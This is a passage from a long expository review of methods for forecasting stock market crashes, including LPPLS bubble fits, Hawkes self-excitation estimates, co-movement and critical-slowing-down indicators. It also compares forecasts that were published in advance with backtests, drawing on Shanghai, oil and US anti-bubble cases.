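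Estimates from real prices also vary widely. Grobys compares three fits to the S&P 500 from 1980 to the end of 1986, one from Sornette's book and two of his own. The fits put t_c at 109, 158 and 294 trading days after the last price, or roughly early June 1987, mid-August 1987 and early March 1988. The crash came on 19 October 1987, 202 trading days after the last price.

Sornette and colleagues agree that "sloppiness is real" but think a suitable procedure can deal with it. They search the possible parameters broadly before refining the best candidates, keep several good fits instead of one, and repeat the fitting on many time windows. They also argue that 834 days is too long for the basic formula, and show that an extended version fits the years from 1980 to 1987 much better.

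A broader search helps when the computer has missed the best fit, but not when many dates fit almost equally well. Fitting many windows gives a spread of dates, but Brée and colleagues point out that this spread exists because the prices hardly constrain t_c, and the spread is not guaranteed to match the true uncertainty.

A more direct way to deal with this problem is to fix t_c at each possible date and refit the other parameters, as Filimonov and Sornette suggested. Plotting the smallest error for each date gives a curve that statisticians call a profile. An analyst can get an interval for t_c from it by keeping every date whose fit is not significantly worse than the best one, so a nearly flat profile gives a very wide interval.

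### Fitting the curve to reshuffled returns

Many users of the model accept an LPPLS pattern as real if the ADF statistic for the residuals is negative enough. In *Log-periodicity* (2026), Grobys tested this practice on series from which he had removed any possible pattern.

He began with monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022 and daily returns from 1980 to 1986. From each set he drew returns at random, with replacement, and compounded them into a new price series of the original length. This mixed returns from calm and volatile periods in random order, so any oscillations in the new series arose by chance. He made 1,000 series from each set, fitted the LPPLS curve to every one within the usual limits, and tested the residuals. He later did the same with gold futures.

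More than 80 per cent of the reshuffled series passed at the 1 per cent level, whereas only about 1 per cent would have passed if the standard tables were right for this purpose.

| Original data | Reshuffled series that passed at the 1% level | Statistic for the real series | Corrected 5% critical value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | 84.8% | −3.23 | −4.68 | 0.596 |
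| S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | 82.8% | −2.62 | −4.69 | 0.813 |
| Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 | 81.0% | −4.62 | −4.66 | 0.058 |

The standard critical value at the 1 per cent level is −2.57, so all three real series would have passed, though the daily S&P 500 only narrowly. But the standard values are for raw data, and these residuals are what is left after fitting a flexible curve to the prices. Because the fitting keeps the curve close to the prices, the residuals will return to zero often, whether or not the curve describes a real pattern.

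Grobys obtained correct critical values from the reshuffled series. The p-value of 0.596 means that 59.6 per cent of the reshuffled monthly series had a more negative statistic than the real one, so the real residuals were not unusual. The daily series was even less unusual. The result for gold was significant at the 10 per cent level but not at 5 per cent. Grobys also reshuffled the monthly returns in blocks averaging about a year long, which preserves some of the clustering of volatile months, and reached the same conclusion.

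These results show that ordinary ADF tables should not be used as evidence for an LPPLS pattern, and they cast doubt on published results that depend on those tables. They do not mean that a full LPPLS warning system would raise false alarms 84.8 per cent of the time. Grobys constrained the fitted parameters to the limits, so every reshuffled series passed that filter automatically, often with a value exactly at a limit. In about a tenth of the fits, t_c was the date of the last price. Lin, Ren and Sornette counted a series only if its parameters satisfied the limits and its residuals also passed, which partly explains their reported rate of 0.2 per cent. Other groups also require a minimum number of oscillations or agreement across many windows, and Grobys did not test those filters.

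The acceleration itself may also be real. Grobys tested the log prices directly for explosive growth, again with corrected critical values. The result for the monthly S&P 500 was significant (p = 0.037), which is evidence that its growth rate has increased over the long run. The test found no significant evidence of explosive growth in the daily series from 1980 to 1986, but that series ended about ten months before the crash, so Sornette and Johansen could object that it omitted the most informative data. Grobys also warns that a test on the whole sample can easily miss a short bubble near its end.

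### A singularity in 2052

In 2001 Johansen and Sornette applied the model to American share prices from 1790 to 1999. They estimated that growth would reach a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years, and forecast a change of regime then. They found a similar date for the growth of the world's population.

Grobys (2023), in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, repeated the exercise with the S&P 500 from January 1871 to November 2022. He first fitted a smooth curve without oscillations, starting the search from four exponents. All four searches put t_c at the earliest date he allowed, the month after the data ended. He then added oscillations and started from 11 values of ω. The estimates of t_c ranged from 2038 to 2055, and the best fit gave June 2050.

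That is close to 2052, but the wide range of results makes the agreement less impressive. Grobys reported a 95 per cent interval from December 2043 to December 2050 and concluded that the singularity would come significantly earlier than Johansen and Sornette had expected. Seven of the 11 estimates fall outside that interval, which he calculated as though the 11 searches were independent measurements, even though they all used the same prices.

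He also accepted the pattern as genuine because the residuals passed the ordinary ADF test, with a statistic of −3.89. Under the corrected critical values in his later paper, a statistic of that size would not be significant even at the 10 per cent level.

In that later paper, Grobys fitted the same monthly series differently and obtained a critical time 36.6 months after November 2022, or about the end of 2025. The estimate had moved by almost 25 years without any new data. He then ran the search from 500 random starting points, and 263 led to a valid solution. Their critical times ranged from 2025 to 2174, the latest date he had allowed, and half were later than 2118. The typical solution's squared error was only about 0.1 per cent larger than the best solution's.

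## Do self-excitation and collective coupling rise before crashes?

Researchers can measure how strongly trading sets off more trading, how closely shares move together and how slowly a market settles after a shock. These measures don't require fitting an LPPLS curve, so they avoid the problem of estimating t_c. But a measure can serve as a warning only if it rises before prices fall and stays low at most other times.

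### Events that trigger events

The usual tool for measuring self-excitation is the Hawkes process, which seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. It treats market activity as a series of events, such as price changes, and describes the rate at which new ones arrive:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i)

Here λ(t) is the event rate at time t, and μ is the background rate of events that come from outside. The sum covers all past events. An event at time t_i raises the rate by φ, which fades over time. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n.

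One outside event directly triggers n others on average, which trigger n² more, and so on. Including the original event, the total is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. This is the source of the earlier figures of 2 events for a ratio of 0.5 and 10 for 0.9. A ratio of 0.95 gives 20 events. All but one of them are triggered, and they make up a fraction n of the total, so a branching ratio of 0.7 means that earlier market activity sets off 70 per cent of events. At n = 1, the critical value, the sum has no limit.

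In this model, an event is "triggered" in a statistical sense if events of its kind tend to follow soon after others. So two traders who respond separately to the same news, a second apart, can look like one trader copying another.

### Fifteen minutes before the flash crash

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette estimated the branching ratio n for S&P 500 futures from January 1998 to August 2010. Their events were more than 24 million changes in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. They fitted the model in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, moving the window forward five minutes at a time. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007.

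The low early figure for n covers the last stage of the dot-com boom, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use n to detect bubbles. Filimonov and Sornette explain that their estimate measures reactions within minutes, many of them by trading algorithms, whereas the herding behind the boom took place over years. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means this version of n cannot warn of the end of such a bubble.

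It did better with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a large order set off a burst of algorithmic trading and American share prices plunged within minutes. The researchers compared this with 27 April 2010, when share prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt. The price falls and trading volumes were similar on the two days. In April, n stayed within its normal range, but in May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at 14:45. This meant that each outside event led to a total of 20 events, counting itself, up from fewer than 4. By 14:30, n had passed its 95th percentile, although the rate of trading still looked much as it had in April.

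This is a real lead of about 15 minutes, but the evidence is one crash and one comparison day, with no count of false alarms. By definition, about one ordinary reading in 20 is above the 95th percentile. At one reading every five minutes, that would be about four a day, often clustered because the windows overlap. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to act.

An exchange that can pause trading at once might find a 15-minute warning useful even with occasional false alarms, but an investor who wants to know whether a boom will end this year needs a warning months ahead. The model also treats upward and downward price changes alike, so n does not indicate direction.

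### Is the market always close to critical?

*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same futures from 1998 to 2011 and found n close to 1 throughout. Bouchaud had already criticized the log-periodic theory.

The two teams made different assumptions about how long an event influences the market. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the influence φ fades exponentially and used windows of up to half an hour, so they could not count slower reactions. Hardiman and his co-authors assumed that it fades as a power law, which has a much longer tail, and used windows of two months.

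They then simulated markets in which n was always exactly 1 but reactions became faster over the years. When they applied the earlier method to these data, it gave values below 1 that rose steadily, much as Filimonov and Sornette had found. On this account, the estimates rose because faster trading brought more of the reactions within half an hour, not because self-excitation had increased since 1998.

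Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on the flash crash, but their result makes longer warnings unlikely. If n is close to 1 in both calm years and crises, forecasters can't use its level to tell them apart.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the other team had mistaken changes in outside activity for self-excitation. Suppose a market has 1,000 price changes on Monday and 4,000 on Tuesday, all independent of one another. A model with a constant background rate can account for the crowding on Tuesday only by treating some price changes as triggered by others.

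They tested this on artificial data, in which they knew the true branching ratio:

| Artificial data | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events, with daily totals from the real market | 0 | About 1 |
| Two periods joined together, with different branching ratios | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two periods joined together, with different branching ratios | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Two periods joined together, with background rates 40% apart | 0.5 | 0.9 |
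| Two periods joined together, with background rates 60% apart | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Independent events that arrive in one-second bundles, but with times assigned to the millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |

When the researchers joined two periods, the estimate was never below the higher of the two true values. The usual check of the model's fit did not reveal the error.

The problem also arises with real news. On 18 September 2007 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75 per cent, when investors had expected 5 per cent, and trading surged. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average pattern of activity over the day, but their method would still count most of a surge far above that average as self-excitation.

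The remedy is to let the background rate vary. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) did this, with a statistical criterion setting how much it could vary, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that n equals 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found the same for S&P 500 futures and the euro-dollar exchange rate. Keeping the background rate constant made little difference in windows of up to two hours, but it could raise the estimate of n by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days.

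As Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge, this correction can also push n towards 0 if the background follows total activity so closely that the model attributes triggered events to outside causes. Sornette also co-wrote all three replies. Even so, a method that gives a value near 1 for data with no triggering provides poor evidence that markets are always critical.

For forecasting, the size of the disagreement between estimates matters more than who is right. The same trading can give a value of 0.7 or 1, depending on the method, so 0.95 may be alarming in one study and normal in another. Even if a forecaster uses only one method, a rise of 0.2 in estimates made over windows of several days might mean that the market has become more fragile or only that some days had more news than others. *The Excess Volatility Puzzle Explained by Financial Noise Amplification from Endogenous Feedbacks* (Sornette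 and Wehrli, 2021) uses the model to explain why prices move more than fundamentals justify, which does not require the model to predict anything.

### Shares that move together

Measures of coupling might warn further ahead, because researchers usually calculate them from months of daily returns. The commonest is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two shares always move in proportion, 0 if their moves are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Suppose that two shares have these returns:

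| Day | Share A | Share B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | +1% |
| 2 | −1% | −1% |
| 3 | +1% | −1% |
| 4 | −1% | +1% |
| 5 | −10% | −10% |

Over the first four days, the shares move in the same direction twice and in opposite directions twice, and their correlation is 0. Including the crash on day 5 lowers each share's average return to −2 per cent. Share A's differences from that average are 3, 1, 3, 1 and −8, and share B's are 3, 1, 1, 3 and −8. The products of the two shares' differences on each day add up to 80. The squared differences add up to 84 for each share, so the five-day correlation is 80/84, or 0.95.

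A single day has raised the correlation from 0 to 0.95, and it will stay high until that day drops out of the window. The average correlation across a market behaves the same way. It will jump during almost any crash, but that jump is no use as a warning. Only windows that end before the crash can show whether correlation rises beforehand.

The absorption ratio, which Kritzman and colleagues proposed, has a similar weakness. It is the fraction of the total variance in returns that a small number of common patterns can explain. If N shares are equally volatile and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the largest pattern explains

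(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

of the variance. In the example, this rises from 50 per cent to 98 per cent on day 5. In a market of ten such shares, an increase in correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the ratio from 28 to 64 per cent. In this simple case, the ratio adds nothing to the average correlation. Real markets contain groups of related shares, and the ratio can reflect such groupings better than an average over all pairs, but large moves still dominate it.

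A measure that counts only whether shares move in the same direction is much less sensitive to a crash. The two shares did so on two of the first four days and three of the full five, so including the fifth day raises the proportion only from 50 to 60 per cent.

Coupling can increase long before a crash. In *Index Cohesive Force Analysis*, Kenett, Shapira and colleagues (2011) compared the correlations between shares in the S&P 500 with those that remained after removing the influence of the index. They found that the American market shifted rapidly into a stiff state, prone to collapse, at the end of 2001. If this was a warning of the 2008 crisis, it came almost seven years early, so the finding is stronger evidence that coupling can reveal fragility than that it can date a crash.

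### A perfect score on four crashes

Harmon, Lagi and colleagues (2015) made the strongest claim for coupling as a warning in *Anticipating Economic Market Crises Using Measures of Collective Panic*. They measured how the fraction of American stocks that rose each day varied over a year. In their model, each stock either copies another stock's direction or responds to outside news. The parameter U measures the strength of news relative to copying. When U is large, different news affects different stocks, and about half of them rise on most days. At the critical value, U = 1, every fraction from none to all is equally likely.

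The estimate of U was 5.79 for 2000 and 1.24 for 2008. According to the fitted curves, at least 80 per cent of stocks moved the same way on about 3 per cent of days in 2000 and 34 per cent of days in 2008. But the figure for 2008 includes the crash itself, and most of the decline in U had happened by 2002, when it was 2.21.

The researchers therefore based their warning on how U had changed over the previous 12 months. A year-long warning began when U had fallen by more than two standard deviations in that time, after a period of rising. They tried equivalent rules on three standard measures of risk, using data from 1985 to 2010. The events to predict were the largest one-day falls in the Dow Jones index, which clustered in 1987, 1997, 2001 and 2008.

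| Measure | Crashes with a warning | Crashes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the S&P 500 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average correlation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average covariance (correlation weighted by the size of moves) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Co-movement (U) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Harmon and colleagues point out that volatility rose mainly when a crash occurred and stayed high afterwards. This makes it a poor leading signal, even though it scored three out of four. The co-movement measure made no mistakes. The chance of getting a perfect score by picking four of the 26 years at random is about 1 in 15,000.

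This calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the rule before they saw the outcomes, but they knew when all four crashes had happened. A threshold of 1.6 standard deviations would have added a false alarm in April 1995, when U had fallen by 1.67 and no crash followed. Using only half of the stocks also added a false alarm.

The success in 2001 is doubtful too, because the market fell on 17 September, the first day of trading after the 11 September attacks. The market may already have been vulnerable, as Harmon and colleagues think, but no measure of share prices could have predicted the attacks. If we leave out 2001 and count 1995 as a false alarm, the probability of doing so well by chance rises to about 1 in 500, which is still low but rests on only three crashes.

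No warning was in force when the dot-com bubble ended in March 2000, but this does not count as a miss because the list includes only the largest one-day falls. The measure would have scored lower if the list had also included long declines.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Another possible warning sign comes from ecology and climate science. As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, just as a ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom of a shallower bowl. Once the bowl has flattened out, a tiny push sends the ball away for good. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down, and they have found it in records of past climate shifts and in experiments with microbes.

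For small pushes, the distance x from the bottom follows

dx = −αx dt + σ dW

where α is the speed of recovery, σ is the size of the random shocks and dW is the random shock itself. After one day, a fraction exp(−α) of any displacement remains. This fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value and the next. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per day, autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The variance of x is σ²/(2α), so it becomes five times as large.

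Rising autocorrelation is better evidence than rising variance that a system is close to a tipping point, because larger shocks alone would raise variance but not autocorrelation.

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for this slowing in the Dow before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They ended the data at the market's peak, at least a month before the date they assigned to each crash, so the crash could not create the signal. They removed the long-term trend from about four years of daily prices and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window of 500 days. Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any crash, but variance rose strongly before all four. Other American, German and British indices gave similar results. The researchers concluded that markets crash because the shocks get larger, not because the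 market reaches a tipping point.

They then searched 115 years of the Dow for every strong rise in variance and found 16. Five preceded the four major crashes (1929 had two), four preceded what the researchers call minor crises, and seven were false alarms. One of the minor crises is an "Israel oil crisis" of October 1983, which is an odd event to count as a crisis for American shares. If we count only the four major crashes, 11 of the 16 alarms were false.

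The lead times varied too much to show when a crash would come. Guttal and colleagues give a range from three months to five years, though the dates in their table imply about two months to a little over four years. They state that rising variance does not predict the timing of a crash. In their most recent data, to September 2015, variance had risen strongly for the Nasdaq and German indices but not for the other three. They wrote that a continued rise could indicate an impending crisis, but they did not give a date or the size of the fall, so nobody can score this as a forecast.

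*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) reports a similar, independent test. The table shows its results for the last 200 trading days before each crisis, with a moving window of 100 days. A value of 1 means the measure rose throughout, and −1 means it fell throughout.

| Crisis and data | Trend in autocorrelation | Trend in standard deviation |
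|---|---|---|
| 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 1997, Hang Seng index | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| 2000, Nasdaq | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2008, TED spread (the extra interest banks pay over the US government) | 0.49 | −0.86 |
| 2008, VIX (the volatility that option prices imply) | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Only the first row shows both of the expected increases. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so even a strong trend can arise by chance. Diks and colleagues used a resampling test to allow for this, and found statistical evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash but mixed or insignificant results for the other three crises.

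The two studies disagree even about the same markets. Guttal and colleagues found no slowing down in the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. Before the 2008 crash they found rising variance, whereas Diks and colleagues found falling variance. Guttal and colleagues used longer windows, removed the trend differently and ended the 2008 data some months earlier. A forecaster has to make the same choices without knowing which of them will give a warning.

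These results count against the idea that a crash is like the ball leaving its bowl, but they are weaker evidence against the LPPLS theory. In the account by Johansen and colleagues, traders' opinions might take longer to settle as imitation approaches its critical strength. The price might not, because rational traders set it and would remove any slow recovery that others could profit from.

### Counting the alarms on ordinary days

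Most of these studies start from well-known crashes and look backwards. Bertschinger and Pfante (2020), in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, instead scored every trading day of the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016, with the onset of a turbulent period as the target. They dated these onsets by fitting a Hawkes process to the largest daily gains and losses and picking the 25 or so days on which its event rate jumped most. The fit used the whole record, so it served only to identify onsets in hindsight.

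The three warning signals come from computer models of how traders interact. The first is a rise in volatility of the kind that critical slowing down would predict, and the second is the recent level of volatility. The third is how common the latest sequence of daily rises and falls has been, because in one of the models crashes follow rare sequences.

The score is the probability that the signal is higher on a day before an onset than on an ordinary day. A useless signal scores 0.5. For the third signal, a useful score would be well below 0.5.

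| Signal | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility rising as in critical slowing down | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Recent level of volatility | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| How common the recent sequence is | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

In simulated markets, the signals were mostly close to perfect when tested on the models they came from. On the real index, Bertschinger and Pfante judged that only the two volatility signals had some skill, and only one day ahead. One-day-ahead tests on 401 individual stocks gave similar results.

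Onsets are so rare that even the best of these scores would produce mostly false alarms. If an analyst set the threshold so that one ordinary day in ten raised an alarm, then with a score of 0.70 she would catch about 7 of the 25 onsets and raise almost 1,700 false alarms. This estimate assumes that readings before onsets and on ordinary days follow normal distributions with the same spread.

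## How warnings found afterwards differ from forecasts made in advance

Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who already knew when the market had fallen. This evidence has some value, because a pattern missing from past crashes is unlikely to predict new ones. But someone who knows the outcome can adjust a method until it fits the crash, often without noticing, which a forecaster cannot do. How much a successful prediction is worth as evidence therefore depends on what the forecaster knew at the time and on what outsiders can check.

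### What each kind of evidence rules out

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fit to all the prices up to the crash | That the formula cannot describe the rise at all | Whether anyone could have found the date beforehand |
| A backtest that stops before the peak | That the fit used the fall itself | Whether the researchers chose the market, the dates or the settings because they worked |
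| A private statement before the event | That the forecaster knew the outcome, if a record survives | What exactly the forecaster said, and how many other private forecasts failed |
| A public window of dates | That the forecaster changed the dates afterwards | Whether other forecasts failed and got less attention |
| A set of sealed forecasts, with every result reported | That the forecaster left out the failures, or that the forecasts moved the market | Whether the successes were luck, if there are only a few |

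Private statements are weak evidence because memories differ, as they did over the 1995 forecast for Japanese government bonds.

A large backtest can be better evidence than a single public forecast, especially if researchers develop the method on one stretch of history and score it on another. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, tested forecasts of S&P 500 rebounds this way. They defined a rebound as any day with the lowest price in the 200 days on either side. They fitted the LPPLS model to 11,662 windows between 1950 and 2009, learned which features of the fits tended to appear near rebounds before 1975, and used those features to raise alarms in the later years.

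Random alarms that cover 20 per cent of the time should miss about 80 per cent of the rebounds. Yan and colleagues report that their alarms did much better than this. This design prevents researchers from picking out individual successes, but Yan and colleagues had the whole record available when they chose the settings, such as the extra 40 days for each alarm.

Researchers often use the word "prediction" for a backtest. In *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble*, Shu and Zhu (2019) analysed a crash from four years earlier. The Shanghai index peaked on 12 June 2015 and lost more than 43 per cent by 26 August. They fitted their model to one set of data windows that all ended on 20 April but started on different dates, and 79 of the fits were acceptable. The middle 60 per cent of the estimated end dates ran from 5 June to 13 July, so they concluded that the model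 could have given the date about two months ahead.

A second set of windows had a fixed start and an end that moved from 27 March to 10 June. The middle 60 per cent of the estimates from these windows ran from 2 June to 3 July. No forecaster could have published that range in advance, because it combines estimates from different days, and the first week of the range had already passed when the last window ended.

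*Real-time Prediction of Bitcoin Bubble Crashes*, by the same two researchers, analyses the previous two years of Bitcoin prices. The LPPLS confidence indicator failed to give effective warnings with daily prices, so they switched to hourly and half-hourly prices, and it did well. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but they switched after seeing the first version fail on the same crashes, so only new crashes can show whether the second version works.

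### The forecasts for Shanghai

Jiang and colleagues backtested the 2007 peak in Shanghai, and they also describe a forecast that two of them made at the time. In early September 2007, Zhou and Sornette concluded that Chinese shares were in a bubble that would end in early 2008. Sornette presented this forecast to hedge-fund managers at a conference in Stockholm on 18 October. The managers thought it impossible because they expected the Chinese government to prevent any turmoil until after the Beijing Olympics in August 2008.

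The Shanghai index had peaked two days before the talk, and the Shenzhen index peaked after it, on 31 October. Jiang and colleagues write that they predicted both Chinese crashes before the observed peaks in the two indices, but for 2007 this is true only of their September analysis, which was private. They describe what followed the talk using a third index, of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong, which peaked on 2 November, fell by 25 per cent in the next 20 days and was down by 77 per cent in late October 2008.

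The forecast date of early 2008 was wrong for all three indices. By 19 March 2008 the Hong Kong-listed index was 45 per cent below its peak. The theory allows a crash before t_c, so this does not contradict it, and the talk was an excellent warning of danger, since Shanghai lost more than 70 per cent in a year. But a manager who relied on the date and stayed invested until the new year would have missed the peak by at least two months. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast was not published and was announced publicly only in the talk.

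On 10 July 2009 the group published a forecast window for the Shanghai index in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* (Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues, 2009). The index had risen by 65 per cent since the start of the year. The group fitted the LPPLS model ten times to prices ending on 9 July, with a different start date each time. All ten fits gave an end date for the bubble between 10 July and 10 August. They called 17 to 27 July, the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the most likely time for a crash, but added that the bubble might deflate more gently.

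The market had its steepest one-day drop in eight months on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August and lost 22 per cent over August. The inner window ended eight days before the peak and two days before the first sharp fall. The range of all ten fits included both dates. An unpublished update five days after the forecast gave a window of 19 July to 3 August, which ended one day before the peak.

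This was a good forecast. If the peak had been equally likely to come on any day of the following year, a 32-day range would have included it only about 9 per cent of the time. An inner window that contains 60 per cent of the estimates will often miss the peak, even if the method is sound.

Later accounts make the forecast look better than it was. Bastiaensen and colleagues had described 10 July to 10 August as the range of all ten fits. Jiang and colleagues describe the same dates as the 10th to 90th percentiles and say that the bubble had an 80 per cent probability of ending between them. Ten overlapping fits cannot support that probability, but Yan and colleagues repeat it. They also reproduce a chart as a record of the advance prediction, although it uses prices up to 31 July, three weeks after the forecast, and Jiang and colleagues had presented it as a backtest.

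They also credit the forecast to two independent groups, one of academics and one of bank employees. Both groups fitted the same model to the same index, so their agreement shows that others can repeat the calculation but adds little evidence that the date was right.

It is less clear what the public knew before the peak of 12 June 2015. Shu and Zhu cite a paper that Sornette and others published later that year, whose title mentions both a "real-time prediction" and a post-mortem. A post-mortem has to follow the crash, so the paper can only look back on any earlier warning. To count as an advance forecast, that warning would need a date before 12 June, a named index and a time window. *Real-time Prediction of Bitcoin Bubble Crashes* credits the same 2015 paper with introducing the confidence indicator. The indicator gives no end date, so a high reading in May 2015 would have signalled danger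 without predicting a crash in June.

### Oil in 2008

In June 2008, when the price of oil had quadrupled since 2003, Sornette, Woodard and Zhou posted *The 2006-2008 Oil Bubble and Beyond*, an analysis of prices up to 27 May. They found that the price had grown faster than exponentially in euros and other major currencies as well as in dollars, so a weak dollar could not be the whole explanation. They judged that the bubble was close to a local peak and might already have reached it, but allowed that this peak might be a pause within a larger bubble that would develop over the coming months and years. They plotted estimates of t_c from three versions of the model but did not state a range of dates in the text.

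Oil peaked at $145.29 a barrel on 3 July and fell by 72 per cent to $40.81 on 5 December. The researchers had publicly called a bubble and said its peak was near, at a time when many people attributed the price to demand from China and India. That deserves credit. But because they allowed for a larger bubble, a brief dip followed by new highs would also have been consistent with what they wrote. (The wording may come from a revision of 22 July, after the peak, although its latest dated reference is from 3 June and it does not mention the fall.)

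By May 2009 the claim had become more precise. Sornette and Woodard wrote that the analysis of May 2008 had predicted a peak between 17 May and 14 July with 80 per cent confidence. Yan and colleagues call this interval the main result of their post-crash analysis. That analysis uses prices up to 23 May, so the first six days of the interval had already passed when the data ended. It also leaves out fits that put t_c six months or more after the last price. When the paper appeared in a journal in 2009, "Evidence of speculation, and prediction" had replaced "and Beyond" in its title.

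The next table compares the windows for these markets.

| Market and type of window | Last prices used | Window | Peak | Date made public | Included the peak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai 2007, forecast | Early September 2007 | Early 2008 | 16 October | 18 October 2007 | No |
| Shanghai 2009, inner window of the forecast | 9 July 2009 | 17–27 July | 4 August | 10 July 2009 | No |
| Shanghai 2009, all ten fits of the forecast | 9 July 2009 | 10 July–10 August | 4 August | 10 July 2009 | Yes |
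| Shanghai 2007, backtest | 10 October 2007 | 20th to 80th percentile | 16 October | 2009 | Yes |
| Shanghai 2009, backtest | 31 July 2009 | 1–26 August | 4 August | After the peak | Yes |
| Oil 2008, post-crash analysis | 23 May 2008 | 17 May–14 July | 3 July | By May 2009 | Yes |
| Shanghai 2015, backtest | 20 April 2015 | 5 June–13 July | 12 June | 2019 | Yes |

All four windows calculated after the event included the peak, but only the widest of the three forecast windows did. One legitimate reason is that the backtests for 2007 and 2009 used prices from the last few weeks before the peak, when t_c is in theory easiest to estimate. But the researchers knew they were stopping six days before the peak in one case and four days before it in the other. A forecaster at the time would have had no reason to trust estimates from those days more than estimates from a month earlier.

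### The American decline that did not continue

The group's best-known failure concerned an anti-bubble, a decline with lengthening oscillations. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent* (2002), Sornette and Zhou noted that the S&P 500 was following much the same path as Japan's Nikkei had eleven years earlier. They fitted the anti-bubble formula to prices up to 24 August 2002 and dated the start of the decline to about 9 August 2000.

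The lengthening waves were easy to see in the index's sharp lows, which came on 12 October and 20 December 2000, 4 April and 21 September 2001, and 23 July 2002. The gaps between these dates were 69, 105, 170 and 305 days, each 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the one before. If the next gap grew by the latest ratio, 305/170, it would last 547 days, and the next low would come on 21 January 2004.

Sornette and Zhou combined this calculation with several versions of the formula. They forecast that the market would rise until the end of 2002 or the first quarter of 2003, fall steeply until some time in the first half of 2004, and then recover. CXO Advisory, a research firm that logged Sornette's successive forecasts, put the predicted high at about 1,000 in the first half of 2003 and the predicted low at under 700 in mid-2004.

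Dumé (2002) reported the forecast for Physics World in *Anti-bubbles hint at fragile economic prospects*, and the two researchers updated it every month on a website. In 2003, they stood by it in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* and said it should be judged over the period from August 2002 to summer 2004. They had specified the index, direction, dates and test period in advance, which few forecasters do.

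The forecast was wrong. The S&P 500 rose for most of 2003, and in June 2004 it stood above 1,100.

Zhou and Sornette handled this well at first. In 2003 they wrote down how they would decide whether the anti-bubble had ended. They would add six months of prices, fit the formula again and check whether its parameters had moved further than noise could explain. *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* reports that by February 2004 all the parameters except the uninformative phase had moved that far. The two researchers concluded that the anti-bubble was over when the market was measured in dollars.

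Zhou and Sornette then measured the index in seven other units. The fits in yen and silver were worse than in dollars, and those in gold, Canadian dollars and Hong Kong dollars were about the same. The fits in pounds and euros looked more convincing, so they concluded that the anti-bubble was continuing for European investors. They suggested that low American interest rates had supported share prices in dollars while weakening the dollar.

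This may have happened, but the forecast was for an index in dollars, and two better fits out of seven are not surprising. The evidence for the euro is also weak, because in their own results the more flexible version of the formula, which lets the frequency of the waves change, has a slightly larger typical error in euros than in dollars (0.045 against 0.043).

In 2005 they revived the forecast in dollars by fitting that version to prices up to 21 March. In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, they judged that the market was "not yet ready for a solid recovery". Sornette and Woodard later identified a stock market bubble that ran from 2004 to 2007, so by Sornette's own account a new bubble had already begun.

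### Is extending a decline a different task?

Lux (2008), in *Applications of Statistical Physics in Finance and Economics*, and the economist J. Barkley Rosser, in an article that year, used the failure to criticise the whole approach. Jiang and colleagues summarise this criticism and accept that the forecast failed, but argue that it was a different kind of forecast from predicting the end of a bubble. The formula for a bubble contains its end date, t_c, but the formula for an anti-bubble contains only its start date and does not determine how long the decline will last.

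They compare estimating when a bubble will end to estimating when a baby will be born, and estimating how long an anti-bubble will last to estimating when that person will die in old age, so they would score the two tasks separately. They add that they need about six months to recognise the end of an anti-bubble, and that their earlier anti-bubble forecasts for Japan and China succeeded.

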